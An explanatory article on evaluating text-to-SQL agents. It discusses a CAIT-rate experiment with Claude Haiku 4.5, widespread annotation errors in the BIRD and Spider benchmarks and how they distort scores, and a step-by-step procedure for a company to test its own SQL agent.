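In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, with each of three prompts. An answer counted as correct if its rows matched those returned by the reference query.

| Prompt | Queries that ran | Correct answers | Correct, but trace fails | CAIT rate | 95% interval |
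|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write SQL directly | 84 | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summarize in prose first | 83 | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Write a contract first | 82 | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

With so few correct answers, the intervals are wide and overlap almost completely, so the experiment can't show that writing a contract first lowers the CAIT rate. Accuracy was low because the researchers used a deliberately simple setup. A weak system probably gets a larger share of its correct answers by luck, so the rates may not apply to a stronger agent.

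The check compares the tables, joins, filters, grouping, aggregates, sorting and limits in the agent's query with those in the reference query. A trace fails if an important part is missing or different, or if the query contradicts the agent's contract. For the manager's question on the original five payments, this check would catch the average over payments, an error that execution accuracy would miss.

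The check can also flag a query that is only written differently from the reference query. If the reference query finds the latest date by sorting and taking the first row, and the agent uses MAX, both return the same date, but their parts don't match. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge this problem, describe the CAIT rate in their experiment as a mixture of confirmed mismatches and queries that the software couldn't verify, and warn against reading it as the share of wrong programs.

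The published counts also show that the check passed queries with correct and wrong answers at about the same rate. Across the three prompts, 249 queries ran. Of the 66 with a correct answer, 31 passed the check (47%). Of the 183 with a wrong answer, 91 passed (50%). A check that measured whether the program was right should pass a much larger share of the queries with correct answers. Some of the 91 may contain errors that the check doesn't look for, and others may be good queries that the benchmark marked as wrong.

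### Errors in the reference queries

Both explanations are plausible because many of the reference queries are faulty. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark that Dutta and Moharir used. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries and wrote a report on each question, and the researchers verified every error it reported. They then looked for similar mistakes in other questions and added errors from an earlier audit.

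They found an error in 263 of the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%). For Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0, they could check only the 121 questions with public reference queries and found errors in 76 (62.8%).

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question's wording | 77 | 37 | The question says "more than", but the query includes the limit. |
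| The query misreads the data or the tables | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows, but the query doesn't add them up. |
| The annotator lacked knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | The notes equate "K-12" with grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten. |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | Two tables contain a diagnosis, and the question doesn't specify which to use. |

Some questions have more than one type of error. The share of questions with a plainly wrong reference result is lower than 52.8%, because the totals include ambiguous questions, where the reference query may be one of several good answers, and because an error doesn't always change the result.

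To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen questions from BIRD's development set and retested 16 systems. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Some systems moved up or down by nine places. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. The systems' ranking on the original 100 questions correlated strongly with their ranking on the full development set (0.85), but only weakly with their ranking after the corrections (0.32). With 100 questions, a few answers can change a system's rank, so the exact positions after correction are also uncertain.

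For six questions, the researchers also had to change the data. One question was which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00", but no lap in the database was long enough to expose this. The researchers corrected the query and added a lap of just over 11 minutes so that other queries with the same fault would fail.

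In the SpotIt study, Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 databases on which the reference query and the query from CSC-SQL, the system with the highest ordinary score, returned different results. CSC-SQL's query was at fault in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in the rest.

For example, one question was to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query's condition was `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The annotator meant to exclude both normal values, but the database treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the query excludes only '-'. All ten systems wrote queries that differed from this reference query. On 36 questions in the benchmark, all ten systems passed the ordinary test but failed SpotIt's. The reference query was faulty for 31 of these questions, and the systems were wrong on only 2.

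Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) audited Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. They attribute over two-thirds of the text-to-SQL systems' apparent failures to flawed reference answers.

### What faulty references do to a CAIT rate

A CAIT rate uses the reference query twice, once to decide whether the answer is correct and once to check the trace. A faulty reference query can therefore raise or lower it. Suppose the benchmark's annotator made the mistake from the beginning, and the reference query itself averages over payments:

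| Data | Agent computes | Answer marked | Trace check | Effect on the CAIT rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five payments | revenue per customer | correct | fails | Counts a right program as invalid |
| Original five payments | average payment | correct | passes | Counts a wrong program as valid |
| Four instalments | revenue per customer | wrong | fails | Leaves out a right answer with a right program |
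| Four instalments | average payment | correct | passes | Counts a wrong answer as correct and valid |

Real systems repeat annotators' mistakes. Jin, Zhu and colleagues found that annotators had often left DISTINCT out of a count. One system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake on two questions and lost credit for both after the annotations were corrected.

If the 100 questions in the CAIT experiment are typical of BIRD Mini-Dev, about 53 of them have some annotation error. Nobody has published a corrected CAIT rate, but an invented review shows how far the figure could move. For the direct prompt, 11 of 20 correct answers failed the check. Suppose a person reads all 100 queries and finds the following:

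- Of the 11 flagged queries, 4 are valid rewrites, 3 are right where the reference query is wrong, and 4 are really wrong.
- Of the 9 correct answers that passed, 1 repeats an error in the reference query, and its answer is wrong.
- Of the 80 answers marked wrong, 6 are right and come from right queries.

There are now 11 + 8 + 6 = 25 correct answers, and 4 of them rest on wrong programs, so the CAIT rate drops from 55% to 16%. The rate could also rise if the check had passed correct answers whose queries contain errors that the check doesn't look for. A published CAIT rate therefore gives the number of traces that someone should read, and reading them determines how many programs are wrong.

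The studies of BIRD suggest that the result depends heavily on the method:

| How the researchers flagged an accepted answer | Systems | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Its query has different parts from the reference query (Dutta and Moharir) | Claude Haiku 4.5 with three prompts | 46–59% |
| Some small database separates the queries (Klopfenstein and colleagues) | ten systems | 15–21% |
| A realistic small database separates the queries (Tremante and colleagues) | the same ten systems | 9–13% |
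| A person blames the system's query for the difference (Klopfenstein and colleagues) | CSC-SQL | about 5% |

The last figure is an estimate. SpotIt flagged 207 of CSC-SQL's roughly 1,090 accepted answers, and 26% of a sample of 50 were the system's fault, which gives about 54 wrong queries, or 5%. The true figure could be higher, because a system's query can also be wrong when the reference query is, and because SpotIt counts queries it can't analyse as correct. The table doesn't measure how much each step removes, because the systems and questions also differ. Still, a rate near 5% is much more plausible for a good system than one near 50%, though it is too high for a company that publishes the numbers.

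### Evaluating one's own agent

A company can avoid many of these problems because it knows its own data and can ask what a question means. The following procedure needs a few hundred questions and someone who can write SQL.

1. **Collect real questions.** Take them from the agent's logs or from people who will use it, and include enough that need joins, ratios, grouping and dates. For each question, write down the definitions that apply and the columns the answer should contain. If two readings are acceptable, keep a reference query for each.

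2. **Check the reference queries.** Have a second person review them, and use a language model to look for further errors. The o3 agent cost $0.44 per BIRD question, and 83% of the questions it flagged had a real error. A person should confirm each one.

3. **Build separating databases.** Keep a snapshot of the real data, and add small copies in which plausible wrong queries fail. *SQLoom* (2026) gives a simple recipe, which is to duplicate rows under new identifiers, move values to the edge of a condition, and add rows where one record can have many, such as payments per customer. Each copy should still obey the database's rules. Someone who knows the business should also confirm that the data could occur.

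For the manager's question, a builder could start with these changes to the original five payments:

| Change | Right answer | Wrong query it exposes | That query's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 3 pays four instalments of 60 | South, 240 | averages over payments | North, 100 |
| South gains a paid account with no payments | North, 150 | uses an inner join | South, 240 |
| South gains a paid account that pays 20 | North, 150 | lists customers 1, 2 and 3 by number | South, 240 |
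| P4 is 150 instead of 240 | North and South, 150 | keeps only one row | one of the two |

All four wrong queries return South with 240 on the original data. The last change also exposes a fault in the reference query at the start, because its LIMIT 1 hides the tie. The builder should correct that query before testing any agent.

Software can build such databases for more complicated queries. ParSEval works through the steps of a reference query and creates some rows that make each condition true and others that make it false, including cases with missing values. Chen and colleagues let the user choose whether columns may be empty and whether repeated rows count. SpotIt+, which is also open source, can search for a database on which two given queries return different results.

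4. **Run the agent once, then rerun its query.** The agent should answer each question using only the real snapshot. Software then takes the recorded query from the trace and runs it on every small database, without asking the agent again, so that every result comes from the same program. For an agent that works in Python, the software has to rerun the whole recorded program with the new tables.

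5. **Choose the comparison for each question.** Treat row order and decimals as in a replay, and count repeated rows if repetition matters. Ignoring the names of columns is usually safe. Ignoring extra columns is fine for "which region", but could hide a mistake if the columns contain two competing figures.

6. **Read the disagreements.** Someone should look at every answer that was correct on the snapshot but whose query failed on a small database, and decide whether the cause is the agent's query, the reference query, an ambiguous question or impossible data. If several different agents disagree with the same reference query, check that query first. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the queries that passed everything, since the databases may all miss the same error, and a sample of the answers marked wrong. After correcting the references and the data, score every agent again.

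7. **Report counts along with percentages.** The builder should publish the number of questions, the answers that were correct on the snapshot, and how many of those rest on a query that a reviewer judged wrong. Dividing the last number by the second gives a reviewed CAIT rate. If 20 of 200 correct answers rest on wrong queries, the rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 15%. An agent with 80% accuracy needs about 250 questions to produce 200 correct answers.

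8. **Keep some questions back.** If the people who improve the agent see every question and database, they may end up fixing only those cases. A separate set, which they don't see, gives a fairer estimate. The company should repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the tables change, and add each wrong answer that users discover, together with a small database that exposes it.
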